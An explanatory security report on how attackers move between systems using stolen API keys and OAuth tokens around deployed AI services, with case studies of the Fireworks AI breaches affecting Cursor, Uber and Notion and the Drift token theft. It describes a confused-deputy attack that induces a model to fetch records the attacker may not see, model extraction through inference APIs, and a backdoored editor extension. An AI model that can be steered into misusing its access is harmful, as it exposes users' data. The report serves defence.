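# Lateral movement through APIs as a threat to deployed AI systems

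## What lateral movement through APIs means for a deployed AI system

Lateral movement is the use of access to one computer system to gain access to others. The term comes from the defence of office networks, where an intruder might take over an employee's laptop, find a password for the file server on it, and then find a password for a more valuable system on the file server. A deployed AI system gives an intruder the same opportunity. It is a chain of programs, possibly run by several companies, that call one another through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Most of these requests carry a key or token to prove the caller is authorized. Anyone who copies the key can make the same requests, and the responses sometimes contain another key.

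*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks on, and defences for, systems that use large language models (LLMs). It counts the user interface, the APIs, the databases and the code that processes inputs and outputs as parts of an LLM system, alongside the model. Such a system has the weaknesses of ordinary software as well as some of its own.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a deployed AI service into five layers. The lowest is model supply, which consists of the training data and the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever has the weights can usually run the model. The second layer is the inference runtime, the software that runs the model for many customers on the same machines. The third is the interface, which authenticates callers, enforces limits and bills for usage. When a company rents a model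 through a public API, the provider operates these three layers. The fourth layer, context assembly, belongs to the company that builds the application. Its code puts together what the model reads: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come before each conversation), the user's question, documents and results from other programs. The fifth layer is the output, which includes the answers that users see and the actions that software carries out.

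Zhou and colleagues also sort attackers into six classes, from users who can only send queries to suppliers who ship tampered models. None of the six covers an outsider who holds the application builder's keys, and the survey excludes general cloud security unless it relates to model serving. That scope is reasonable for a survey of language-model research, but it leaves out most lateral movement with stolen keys.

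### One question, five calls

An online furniture shop might run a chatbot for its customers. A customer logs in and asks where her sofa is and whether she can still return it.

1. Her browser sends the question to the shop's chatbot server. It attaches a session token, which the server issued when she logged in.
2. The chatbot server adds the system prompt and sends everything to an AI gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. The credential for this call is a gateway key that the shop's engineers created for the chatbot.
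3. The gateway passes the text to the model provider and attaches the shop's provider API key. The provider bills the shop for whatever arrives with that key. The model's reply is a request for two lookups, one for the returns policy and one for the order.
4. The chatbot server searches the document store, an outside service where the shop keeps its policies and manuals, using an API key for that service.
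5. The chatbot server asks the customer database for the order. It logs in with the password of a service account, which is an identity for software and not for a person.

The server then repeats the second and third calls with the results attached, and the model writes the answer.

A credential is anything that proves a right of access. The chain uses five credentials, one of which the customer holds. The other four are secrets, which are credentials stored where software can read them, such as in an environment variable. Three are on the chatbot server and one is on the gateway. If an employee also connects the chatbot to her mailbox, that adds an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password.

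Each credential has a scope, the list of actions and data it permits. The database might have one endpoint (an address at which an API accepts requests) for reading an order and another for cancelling it. A careful engineer gives the chatbot's service account access only to the first, but a hurried one gives it access to both because the chatbot still works and the extra access draws no complaints. The document store serves many companies and keeps a separate share, called a tenant, for each one, including the shop.

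### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. When the fifth call arrives, the database authenticates the caller by checking the service account's password and authorises the call by checking that the account's scope covers reading orders.

That is less than *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* recommends (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025; updated March 2026). Under these guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, every service should check both the calling program and the person behind the call, at every step of the chain. For the sofa order, that means checking whether the caller is the chatbot server, whether the chatbot server may read orders, which customer is asking, and whether she may read this order.

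Many companies stop short of that. Chandramouli and Butcher explain that the programs in a chain require so many kinds of credential that developers struggle to handle them all correctly, so an organisation may check callers only once, at the outer edge. In the shop's case, the service account can read every customer's orders because the chatbot serves every customer. If there is a rule limiting each customer to her own orders, it is in the chatbot's code, so someone who copies the service account's password and calls the database directly bypasses it.

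An attacker can also get a credential's holder to use it for them, without stealing it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a caller with few rights tricks a program with many rights into using them on the caller's behalf. Chandramouli and Butcher rank it among the biggest risks wherever one program exchanges credentials for several callers. Language models make the problem worse because the operator's instructions, the user's words and text from outside documents all enter the model as one sequence. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism to enforce a ranking among them. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) concludes that if a model can read several users' financial records, an attacker may induce it to fetch records the attacker has no right to see. Designers should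 therefore deny the model any access that they would deny the attacker.

### Why the traffic looks normal

In an office network, an intruder often has to install a program or exploit a flaw on each new machine. An attacker moving through APIs can send requests from their own computer with a copied key, and the servers answer because the key is valid and the requests are within its scope. The attack may involve no malware, and no break-in to any machine after the first key is stolen.

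*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, notes that attackers are harder to detect when they use legitimate credentials. The entry most relevant here, *Application Access Token*, covers stolen tokens that attackers use in place of a login to make authorised API requests, including requests to chatbots and other AI services.

A stolen token lets an attacker skip the login, so a second factor, such as a code on a phone, does nothing to stop them. Changing the password may not help either. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1550.001 Application Access Token*, which reproduces an entry from MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, makes both points. It also describes how an attacker with stolen Amazon Web Services credentials can create a new session that may persist after the owner deactivates the original credentials.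 Even the company that runs the API may have trouble spotting the abuse, because the calls still fit a legitimate workflow.

At the furniture shop, the database log would show the chatbot's service account reading orders, which it does all day. The number of reads, the hour or the network address might stand out if someone has recorded what is normal. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* suggests another sign, a token in use on a machine with no matching login session. That helps where people log in to machines, but a program that calls an API has no such session even in normal use.

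### The credential graph

Draw every system as a point, and draw an arrow from A to B wherever A holds something that opens B. The result is a credential graph. Leaving out the customer's browser, the shop's graph has four arrows:

- chatbot server → AI gateway (gateway key)
- AI gateway → model provider account (provider API key)
- chatbot server → document store (API key)
- chatbot server → customer database (service account)

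The blast radius of a system A, written R(A), is everything that an attacker who controls A can reach by following the arrows. For every arrow from A to B, R(A) contains B and all of R(B). So R(chatbot server) contains the other four systems, R(AI gateway) contains only the model provider account, and R(document store) is empty.

Suppose an engineer once pasted the chatbot server's administrator password into a troubleshooting guide that is still in the document store. That adds an arrow from the document store to the chatbot server, so R(document store), which was empty, now contains every other system in the drawing, even though the store's software and access rules haven't changed. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, an essay by the security engineer John Lambert, describes a similar "hidden edge" between two separate networks when one person uses the same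 password in both. Some arrows don't need a stored password. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1550.001 Application Access Token Mappings* gives the example of a stolen token for someone's main email account. The thief can request password resets at the victim's other services and read the reset emails.

The formula for R overstates the danger in one respect. An arrow may give the attacker only partial access to B, and he can go further only if that access exposes a credential or lets him use one. With the chatbot's gateway key, he can send prompts to the model at the shop's expense, but he can't read the provider key that the gateway attaches. *The State of APM* (2025), a podcast episode from SpecterOps, a company that maps such paths, similarly distinguishes an access graph, which records who can reach what, from an attack graph, which follows the control an intruder accumulates from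 one compromised identity to the next. The episode estimates that environments with millions of relationships often contain billions of potential attack paths.

Few companies could draw their full graph. According to Chandramouli and Butcher, most have incomplete lists of their APIs, missing, for example, undocumented test APIs and old ones that nobody switched off. Some arrows begin outside the company. If the document store's vendor holds a credential that opens every tenant, the shop is within the vendor's blast radius, however the shop manages its own passwords. AI adds points with many outgoing arrows. MITRE's ATLAS entry for lateral movement, added in October 2025, lists model registries, vector databases and training pipelines as possible targets. It singles out AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

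### Flaws that add arrows or widen them

The attacks described so far require a credential, or a program that will use one on the attacker's behalf. A badly built API can remove the need for either. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, keeps a list of the ten main API risks because many APIs never go through rigorous security testing. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* summarises the latest edition, from 2023. Three of the listed flaws matter most for AI systems.

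Missing authentication, which the list classes as broken authentication, means that an endpoint answers requests from anyone who finds it, so the graph has an arrow from the whole internet to the system. The request may carry a token that the application never checks. Chandramouli and Butcher note that this is often because of a bug or a wrong setting.

Broken object-level authorisation is first on the list. Palo Alto Networks explains it as an incomplete check: the API confirms who the caller is and that she may use the order-lookup function, but not that this particular order is hers. A customer who changes the order number in her request receives a stranger's order. In graph terms, an arrow that should lead to one record leads to all of them. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends identifiers that nobody can guess and a permission check on every request. The check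 matters more, since such an identifier may still turn up in a log or a forwarded link. A chatbot whose service account can read every order will have this flaw if its code passes along whatever order number the user types, because the database will return the order.

Unrestricted resource consumption means that nothing limits how much a caller may use. With AI, the cost can climb quickly because a small request can trigger a lot of expensive computation. Chandramouli and Butcher report that companies already run up large unplanned bills by accidentally overusing AI APIs. A limit on requests also limits how many customer records a thief can copy before someone notices.

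### What the attackers want

Attackers who move through an AI system have three main aims.

- **Taking data:** they copy customer records, files, conversations or agent traces, the stored records of what an AI agent read, wrote and ran during a task.
- **Taking the model:** they obtain the weights or a working imitation, and can then use the model without its owner.
- **Changing what the model does:** they alter its system prompt, its reference documents or its weights, so that it gives users the answers the attacker wants.

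A fourth motive is to profit from the model access itself. In LLMjacking, a thief uses or resells access to a language model at the account holder's expense. This makes a gateway that holds many provider keys a target even if the company behind it has nothing else to steal.

ATLAS separates two ways of stealing a model. Weight exfiltration, which means copying the weights out of the system that holds them, falls under "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", the entry for theft by ordinary hacking. Theft through an inference API, which takes questions and returns the model's answers, falls under "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". MITRE divides this second entry into three techniques. An attacker can infer whether a given record was in the training data, reconstruct training data from the confidence scores that some models return, or extract the model by sending it many queries and training a second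 model on the answers, a form of distillation. MITRE grades extraction as "realized" and the other two as "feasible".

Weight exfiltration usually means getting into a storage system that should be closed to outsiders, and lateral movement is one way to do that. Extraction requires only permission to query the model, which a paying customer already has. With a stolen key, the attacker can send those queries under the key owner's name and at the owner's expense.

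For the third aim, ATLAS has "Manipulate AI Model", which covers changes to the weights and, since July 2026, to instructions packaged in the same file. Reselling access, or LLMjacking, counts as resource hijacking, which is how MITRE classifies the use of AI resources for the attacker's own purposes. MITRE reserves "Cost Harvesting" for attackers who run up a victim's bill in order to hurt the victim, whereas a reseller wants the access and the bill is only a by-product.

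## Fireworks AI, 2026: one supplier's credentials lead to Cursor, Uber and Notion

Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, runs and trains AI models for other companies. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026, and by the middle of November three of its customers had reported breaches of their own. They were Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, the ride-hailing company Uber, and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Cursor and Uber had data stolen from storage they had set up themselves, which Fireworks had credentials to read. At Cursor, the attacker found more credentials in the stolen data and used them to gain further access, until they could replace a program that Cursor's users download.

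### Why Fireworks held other companies' keys and data

Fireworks is best known for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. It specialises in open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company could run such a model on its own machines, but *Fireworks AI* (Bordeaux, 2026) argues that doing this reliably and economically has become the main challenge for many businesses. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, says Fireworks handles more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day.

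In the furniture shop's credential graph, no arrow left the model provider, so an intruder there could not have reached the shop's other systems. Fireworks did have arrows leading back to its customers, and the public ones came mostly from its second business, training.

Fireworks uses a customer's examples to adjust an open model's weights so that the model does that customer's work better. Under the standard arrangement in Fireworks AI's *Secure Training*, the customer uploads the dataset to storage that Fireworks manages. Fireworks also keeps logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, for 30 days so that the customer can restart a job. Its storage therefore contains its customers' datasets and partly trained models at any given time.

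Customers gave Fireworks the keys for use in reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces answers, a small program called an evaluator scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer writes the evaluator, which may have to call other services, for instance to look something up in a database or to have another company's model grade an answer. Those calls need credentials. According to Fireworks AI's *Using Secrets*, the customer enters these credentials on a web page, and Fireworks passes them to the evaluator as environment variables, which are named values that a program can read while it runs.

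In later instructions, Fireworks AI tells customers to keep credentials in this store and never to write them into evaluator code or datasets. That is good advice for any single customer. But when many customers follow it, one supplier holds all their keys, and an intruder who can read the environment variables of evaluation jobs can read the keys to many customers' systems.

### Two intrusions in one month

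On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the first bulletin, which Fireworks published three days later. The intruder had read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, including API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

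Fireworks hired Unit 42, the incident investigators of Palo Alto Networks, and published an update on 9 November. The investigation of the early October breach had found that the intruder also reached account and billing information. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the company as saying that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" were also reached for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, has the fullest list of what the attacks exposed. The billing data included addresses, invoices, account balances and records of how much computing a customer had used. The attacks also exposed details of whatever customers had set up on the platform, such as names, descriptions and creation dates.

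"Incomplete models" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training runs, which are working models but less well trained, or a few of the many files that make up a finished model, which may be useless without the rest. The wording in 杨's report is closer to "unfinished", which favours checkpoints, but it is a translation of the company's English. If a model was built from an open one, the thief could have downloaded most of it for free anyway, and the valuable part is what training on the customer's data added.

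The second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach those machines and run their own program on them. Fireworks said there was "additional customer data impact". Bloomberg's source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, told Claims Journal's reporters that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data. Customer data was evidently accessible from these machines, even though engineers use development machines for experiments rather than to serve customers.

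According to 杨, Fireworks detected this second intrusion the same day and has seen no successful access to its customer-facing systems since 25 October. 杨 says that in response, Fireworks replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unneeded high-level permissions, closed off routes between parts of its network and stopped the attacker from creating new credentials. It also disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch jobs and for training on stored datasets, and moved some training into an isolated environment.

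The number of customers affected is still unclear. Fireworks said only that it was a "limited number of customer accounts" and gave neither Greig nor the public a figure. The company has more than 10,000 customers, so "limited" could mean a dozen accounts or several hundred.

Fireworks has been more specific about what the intruders did not get. It does not store payment card numbers, so those were safe. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that the company has also found no impact to three products: its inference service, its Training SDK (a toolkit with which customers control training from their own machines) and Nexus. These statements cover only what investigators have found so far, and a similar statement about datasets in the company's first bulletin stood for only a month. Still, the November version is more reliable than the October one because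 it came after an outside firm had investigated.

### Cursor: from a read-only key to a tampered extension

The path below follows *An update on our recent security incident*, which Cursor posted on 13 November. It is the most detailed account that any of the three customers has published.

1. **Fireworks to the storage bucket.** Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a bucket, a container for files in a cloud service, through which it shared data with Fireworks. The attacker got the key from Fireworks and copied data out of the bucket.
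2. **The bucket to credentials.** The bucket contained traces from Cursor's coding agents. Cursor had removed credentials from the traces before sharing them, but a small number still had some in them.
3. **Credentials to office tools.** Those credentials opened several online services that Cursor uses to run its business.
4. **Office tools to more data and more credentials.** The attacker got into archived source code, customer support messages and emails, usage figures, contact details and summaries of some agent conversations. Some of the support messages contained credentials that users had sent in.
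5. **Internal data to the extension cache.** A credential from Cursor's internal data let the attacker write to the cache from which Cursor serves extensions, the add-ons that users install in the editor.
6. **The cache to users' computers.** On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the cache.

Cursor had sensibly made the first key read-only, so whoever held it could not change or delete anything in the bucket. But the files in the bucket contained other keys with wider permissions, which eventually let the attacker change software that Cursor distributes. The hypothetical furniture shop had the same weakness, a forgotten administrator password in its troubleshooting guide. An auditor could have learned very little about the vendor key's blast radius from its scope.

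#### Why agent traces contain working credentials

A coding agent opens files and runs commands, and its trace records what it finds. If the agent reads a settings file that contains a database password, the password ends up in the trace. A developer might also paste an API key into the conversation so that the agent can test something. Software that removes credentials from traces usually looks for known patterns, so it recognises a key from a well-known service more easily than a password that somebody made up.

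Companies have a strong reason to keep these records, because traces of real work are good for training better agents. They copy the records to suppliers for the same reason. The traces in Cursor's bucket came from sessions where users had not switched on Privacy Mode, and Cursor was permitted to use them for training.

Most of the traces dated from 2025, so some of the credentials were probably many months old when the attacker tried them, and they still worked. The people who had typed or stored them hadn't revoked them because they had no reason to suspect that their keys were in a training dataset.

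Cursor hasn't said whose credentials opened its own office tools. They most likely belonged to Cursor employees, who presumably use the company's editor for work and whose sessions would have been mixed in with other users' sessions. If so, Cursor's engineers unknowingly supplied the credentials for the third step of the attack.

Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. These figures measure the direct harm to customers, but not how far an attacker can go, because one working credential would have been enough for the third step.

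#### The Claude Code extension

Cursor's marketplace gets extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and serves downloads from its cache. The attacker altered only the cached copies. Anthropic's product had no flaw, so anyone who checked it or the registry would have found nothing wrong.

The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October. The notice listed version 2.1.313, and the later update added 2.1.312. At most 5,000 users requested the affected copies, and the attacker could have controlled the computers of far fewer.

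The extension contained a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to log in later. It was supposed to install the attacker's login key on the computer, switch on the computer's remote-login service and open a connection to the attacker's server. Switching on that service requires administrator rights, which an extension does not have on most Mac and Windows computers. The code also had errors. Cursor concluded that the login would fail unless someone had started the editor with administrator rights, which is very unusual. The hosting company later took the attacker's server offline, so the backdoor can no longer connect to it.

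Although the attack mostly failed, the extension still installed the attacker's key and a script that kept retrying on affected computers. It also sent back the user's name, email address, network address and the names of the environment variables. Those names alone don't give access to anything, but they reveal which services a developer has keys for. Uninstalling the extension left the extra scripts in place, so Cursor told affected users to clean the machine and replace every credential on it.

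The attacker never reached Cursor's production servers, its customers' code repositories, the keys it uses to sign releases, or the separate system that holds the editor's code. If the attacker had been able to reach the editor's updates from the office tools, the last step would have put every Cursor user at risk rather than 5,000.

Cursor's numbered account places the malicious extension after its monitoring had detected the intruder and its staff had started cancelling credentials. If the account is chronological, the attacker still had at least one working credential at that point. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it. It has since replaced all the credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure, and moved its inference away from Fireworks.

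### Uber: valid credentials and silent alerts

The path to Uber's data was much shorter. Uber had built a cloud storage environment for its vendor and put driver's licence data in it, according to David, who cites the notice Uber filed in Iowa. On 7 October someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read the data. The Reuters report *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), published in Claims Journal, describes the vendor only as a service provider. Bot Mutiny credits the news site TechCrunch with identifying it as Fireworks.

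That date is one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its internal credentials and started to contain it. Fireworks could cancel its own credentials immediately, but if the intruder was using a key that a customer had issued, only that customer could cancel it. Uber heard from the provider on 9 October and cut the data connections the same day. By then the intruder could have been using a copied key for at least two days. On 13 October the investigation established that someone had used the credentials to access Uber's data, according to the Reuters report *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

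Uber's alerts did not fire. The credentials were genuine and the vendor was allowed to read these files, so the theft looked like ordinary use. One possible remedy is to restrict which networks suppliers' credentials work from, as Cursor has now done wherever possible.

Michal Komorski, a former driver, alleges in a lawsuit that the stolen data comprised images of driver's licences and information extracted from them, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). He also alleges that Fireworks was responsible for access to the storage environment and its control. This could be true even though Uber had built the environment. Uber could have limited the key's access, and Fireworks could have guarded the key better.

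The known number of people affected rose quickly as states published their figures. On 14 November, EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) counted 7,870 people across Rhode Island (1,873), Massachusetts (2,567) and South Carolina (3,430). Three days later, Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) reported more than 149,000.

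### Notion: chat transcripts in a stored dataset

Notion used Fireworks to run open models that answered users' requests and to sort chats into categories. The sorting was for a feature called Insights, which showed customers how their own staff were using Notion's AI. The attacker got transcripts of chats that Notion had sent for sorting.

The discovery took a week and went wrong at first. Notion (2026) sets out the dates:

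- **2 November:** Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of its data. Notion looked into it and found only artificial test data.
- **3 and 4 November:** Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there.
- **6 November:** Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all.
- **8 November:** Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, in which Notion found real chat transcripts.
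- **9 November:** Notion contacted the customers affected.

Notion had already deleted its files at Fireworks when it learned that it needed to examine customer data, so it worked from the dataset that Fireworks supplied. The deletion was a reasonable precaution, but it did not affect the copies that the attacker already had.

The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces (a workspace is a customer's shared area). For the great majority of these workspaces, the chats had no attached data showing who wrote them or where they came from. The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, which are whatever the AI fetched from other programs. Cursor's traces did include these results, which are one of the likelier places to find a key.

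Removing the labels protects people only partly. A chat about a company's plans may well name the company, and a thief who finds an API key in an unlabelled transcript can simply try it without knowing whose it is. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into its AI. On 17 November, Gonzales (2026) reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* that Notion had disclosed the exposure of API keys for other companies' services.

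### Why zero data retention did not cover these files

Fireworks promises its customers "zero data retention" for open models. According to Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention*, prompts and answers exist only in the machine's working memory while it handles the request, or for several minutes longer if the system is reusing parts of a prompt to save time. Unless the customer opts in, Fireworks does not write them to permanent storage, so an intruder should find no prompts or answers from previous days.

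That works for a single question and answer, but not for a batch job. The customer uploads a file with perhaps thousands of requests, Fireworks processes them when it has machines free, and the customer collects a file of results. The data has to be stored in the meantime, so zero data retention does not apply to the Batch API. By default, it does not apply to the Responses API either, which can store whole conversations for up to 30 days so that an application can continue them. Training datasets also have to be stored, because the training software reads them repeatedly.

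Customers could easily have missed this. On 25 May 2026 Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention*, an earlier copy of the same page, named the Responses API as the exception and stated that all other Fireworks services followed the policy, without mentioning the Batch API. Fireworks had added the Batch API to the page by 2 December, but whether it did so before or after the breach is unknown. The May page allowed storage when a customer explicitly opted in to logging for certain advanced features, and Fireworks could argue that uploading a file is a choice to store it. That accurately describes how batch jobs work, but it seems a stretch as a reading of the page.

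Fireworks also offers large customers a setting that enforces zero retention across an account. Its chief executive, Lin Qiao, described the setting's limits in EconoTimes' *Fireworks' Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026). The setting is off by default. Once on, it blocks batch jobs and uploads that need storage, but files from earlier jobs stay until the customer deletes them. Qiao added that OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Google handle their batch services similarly.

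Notion disagrees about who was responsible. It told reporters that its contract barred Fireworks from retaining the Insights conversations. Qiao's comments suggest that Fireworks considers customers responsible for deleting their batch files. The two companies probably disagree about whether a file counts as retained when one company uploads it and neither deletes it. This interpretation assumes that Insights used batch files, which fits Notion's description of "classification jobs", but Notion's advisory does not confirm it.

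Fireworks seems to have kept its promise for live requests. 杨 reports that the company has no evidence of leaked prompts, answers or inference traffic. The customers who lost data had given Fireworks more than live requests. Notion had stored files with it, and Cursor and Uber had given it access to their own storage, which a promise about what Fireworks writes to its disks could not have protected.

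Fireworks AI suggests that customers with the strictest requirements keep the training dataset in their own bucket and let Fireworks read it from there. This keeps copies from piling up at Fireworks, but it does not stop an intruder who has taken over the identity that Fireworks uses to read the bucket. The documented setup usually relies on short-lived tokens, so a stolen one soon becomes useless, whereas Cursor's "access key" sounds long-lived. Even short-lived tokens would not help much against someone who controlled the system that requests them.

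Customers can also use Fireworks' Training API, which lets them keep the dataset on their own systems and send small pieces of it during training. Fireworks then has no stored dataset for an attacker to steal, although it still keeps the checkpoints for 30 days.

### Was it one intrusion?

Fireworks has acknowledged both October events. Cursor states that the key came from Fireworks, and Notion states that its transcripts did. The account that one thief took one set of credentials at Fireworks and used them to steal from three customers is still partly guesswork.

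Nobody outside the investigation knows how the internal credentials were first stolen. David noted on 15 November that Fireworks had not explained it and was still investigating. The timeline in Komorski's lawsuit, filed two days later, begins with the discovery on 6 October, not with the theft. An attacker could have had the credentials for a day before that or for months.

As of 15 November, none of the companies had confirmed that a single intrusion led to all three customer breaches. The dates and the type of access narrow the possibilities a little.

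| | Cursor | Uber | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker read | Agent traces | Driver's licence data | AI chat transcripts |
| Who provided the storage | Cursor | Uber | Fireworks |
| How the attacker got in | Access key issued to Fireworks | Vendor's valid credentials, exact type not public | Through Fireworks' systems |
| Earliest date made public | 29 October, when the extension appeared | 7 October, when the data was accessed | 2 November, when Fireworks warned Notion |

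The theft from Uber happened more than two weeks before the second intrusion, so the second intrusion can't have caused it. If a single intrusion led to all three incidents, it must have been the first. That's possible, because the first intruder reached both secrets and datasets, which would also account for Cursor's key and Notion's transcripts. But the second intrusion exposed customer data too, and the dates for Cursor and Notion fit both intrusions equally well. Fireworks warned Notion only after the second intrusion, which might suggest that this intrusion exposed Notion's transcripts, or might just reflect how long the investigation of the first took.

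The same people could also have carried out both intrusions. Fireworks attributes the early October attack to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models (LLMjacking). The reports differ on whether this attribution covers the later attack. Greig presents both breaches as part of the same wave of attacks, and the sentence he quotes from the update refers to "the unauthorized third party", as though it had already been mentioned. But Bloomberg reported that Fireworks had given no information about who was behind the second breach.

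The attack on Cursor's users would suit such a group, since developers' computers hold many keys to language models, but it would also suit plenty of other criminals.

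## Drift and Context.ai: access tokens held by AI apps

Fireworks' customers created keys and gave them to their supplier, but people who connect an AI app to their email or sales records usually never see a key. They click "Allow", and the service that holds the data issues a token directly to the app. In 2025 and 2026, attackers stole such tokens from two AI vendors. Tokens from Drift, a chatbot for company websites, gave access to the sales and support records of probably hundreds of organisations. Attackers used a token from Context.ai, which ran an AI office tool, to get into the systems of Vercel, which hosts other companies' web applications.

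### How an app gets its token

The standard behind the "Allow" button is OAuth, which Hardt (2012) set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*.

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop connects an AI writing assistant to her Google account.

1. The assistant's website sends her browser to Google with a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading her email and editing her files.
2. Google asks for her password and a code from her phone. She types both on Google's page, so the assistant never sees them.
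3. Google shows her the list of scopes and asks for her consent. She clicks "Allow".
4. Google sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token and, if it asked for lasting access, a refresh token.
5. The server attaches the access token to each request for her email or files. Google says these tokens usually last an hour.
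6. When the access token expires, the server sends Google the refresh token and gets a new access token. It can keep doing this for months, including while she is on holiday.

Google checks her password and phone only in step 2. After that, it normally accepts the access token from any computer that sends it, so a thief needs neither the password nor the phone. A refresh token is a little harder to abuse. If an app has its own secret to identify itself, the OAuth 2.0 standard lets only that app use the refresh tokens issued to it (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, 2025). But the app's server needs both the refresh token and the secret, so an intruder who gets into the vendor's cloud account may well find them together.

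The token can also keep working long after the employee stops using the assistant. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, notes that OAuth has no rule on when a refresh token expires. Each service therefore sets its own. Signing out of Google does not cancel the token. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) lists the events that do, including the user revoking the app's access and six months without use. The six-month limit still applied in April 2026, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), which summarises Google's documentation. The limit offers little protection against theft, because a thief who uses the token keeps it active. Changing the password cancels tokens for certain products, mainly email, but leaves others working.

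Some attackers trick employees into granting them an access token instead of stealing one. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes criminals who phoned companies, posed as IT support and talked employees into approving a malicious app. The same alert covers the Drift thieves, who used stolen tokens.

### Drift: the theft from hundreds of companies

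Salesloft, a sales software company, bought Drift in February 2024. Drift's customers put its chat window on their websites and connected it to the programs their sales staff use. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* counts 58 programs that Drift could connect to. The most important was Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and customer support correspondence. Drift held the tokens for these connections, so in the credential graph it had arrows to all of its customers, much as Fireworks did.

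Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that from March to June 2025 the attacker had access to the company's account at GitHub, a service for storing code, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and took the customers' OAuth tokens, which gave access to the customers' data.

In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not said how the attacker got into GitHub or AWS, or why the OAuth tokens were in the cloud account. According to a later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, the attacker used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and copied secrets from environment variables. The attacker probably used one of these secrets to get into the AWS account, though Salesloft hasn't confirmed it. How the attacker first got into GitHub is still unknown.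 An app that works while its users are away has to store their tokens somewhere, so how well Drift protected the tokens matters more than why they were in the cloud account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 to 18 August 2025, and possibly a little longer. The attacker counted the records in a customer's account, copied large numbers of them, and searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted to collect credentials. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of mailboxes in Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations.

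#### Five days inside Cloudflare's support records

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published a timeline of the attack, precise to the second. The attacker entered its Salesforce account late on 12 August and listed the kinds of records there. Over the next two days they worked out how Cloudflare's support team handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce allowed. They returned on 16 August to count the support cases. The next day they connected from a new address, copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

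The attacker came back over five days, which a single one-hour access token would not have allowed, so they probably had refresh tokens or could still get new access tokens from Drift.

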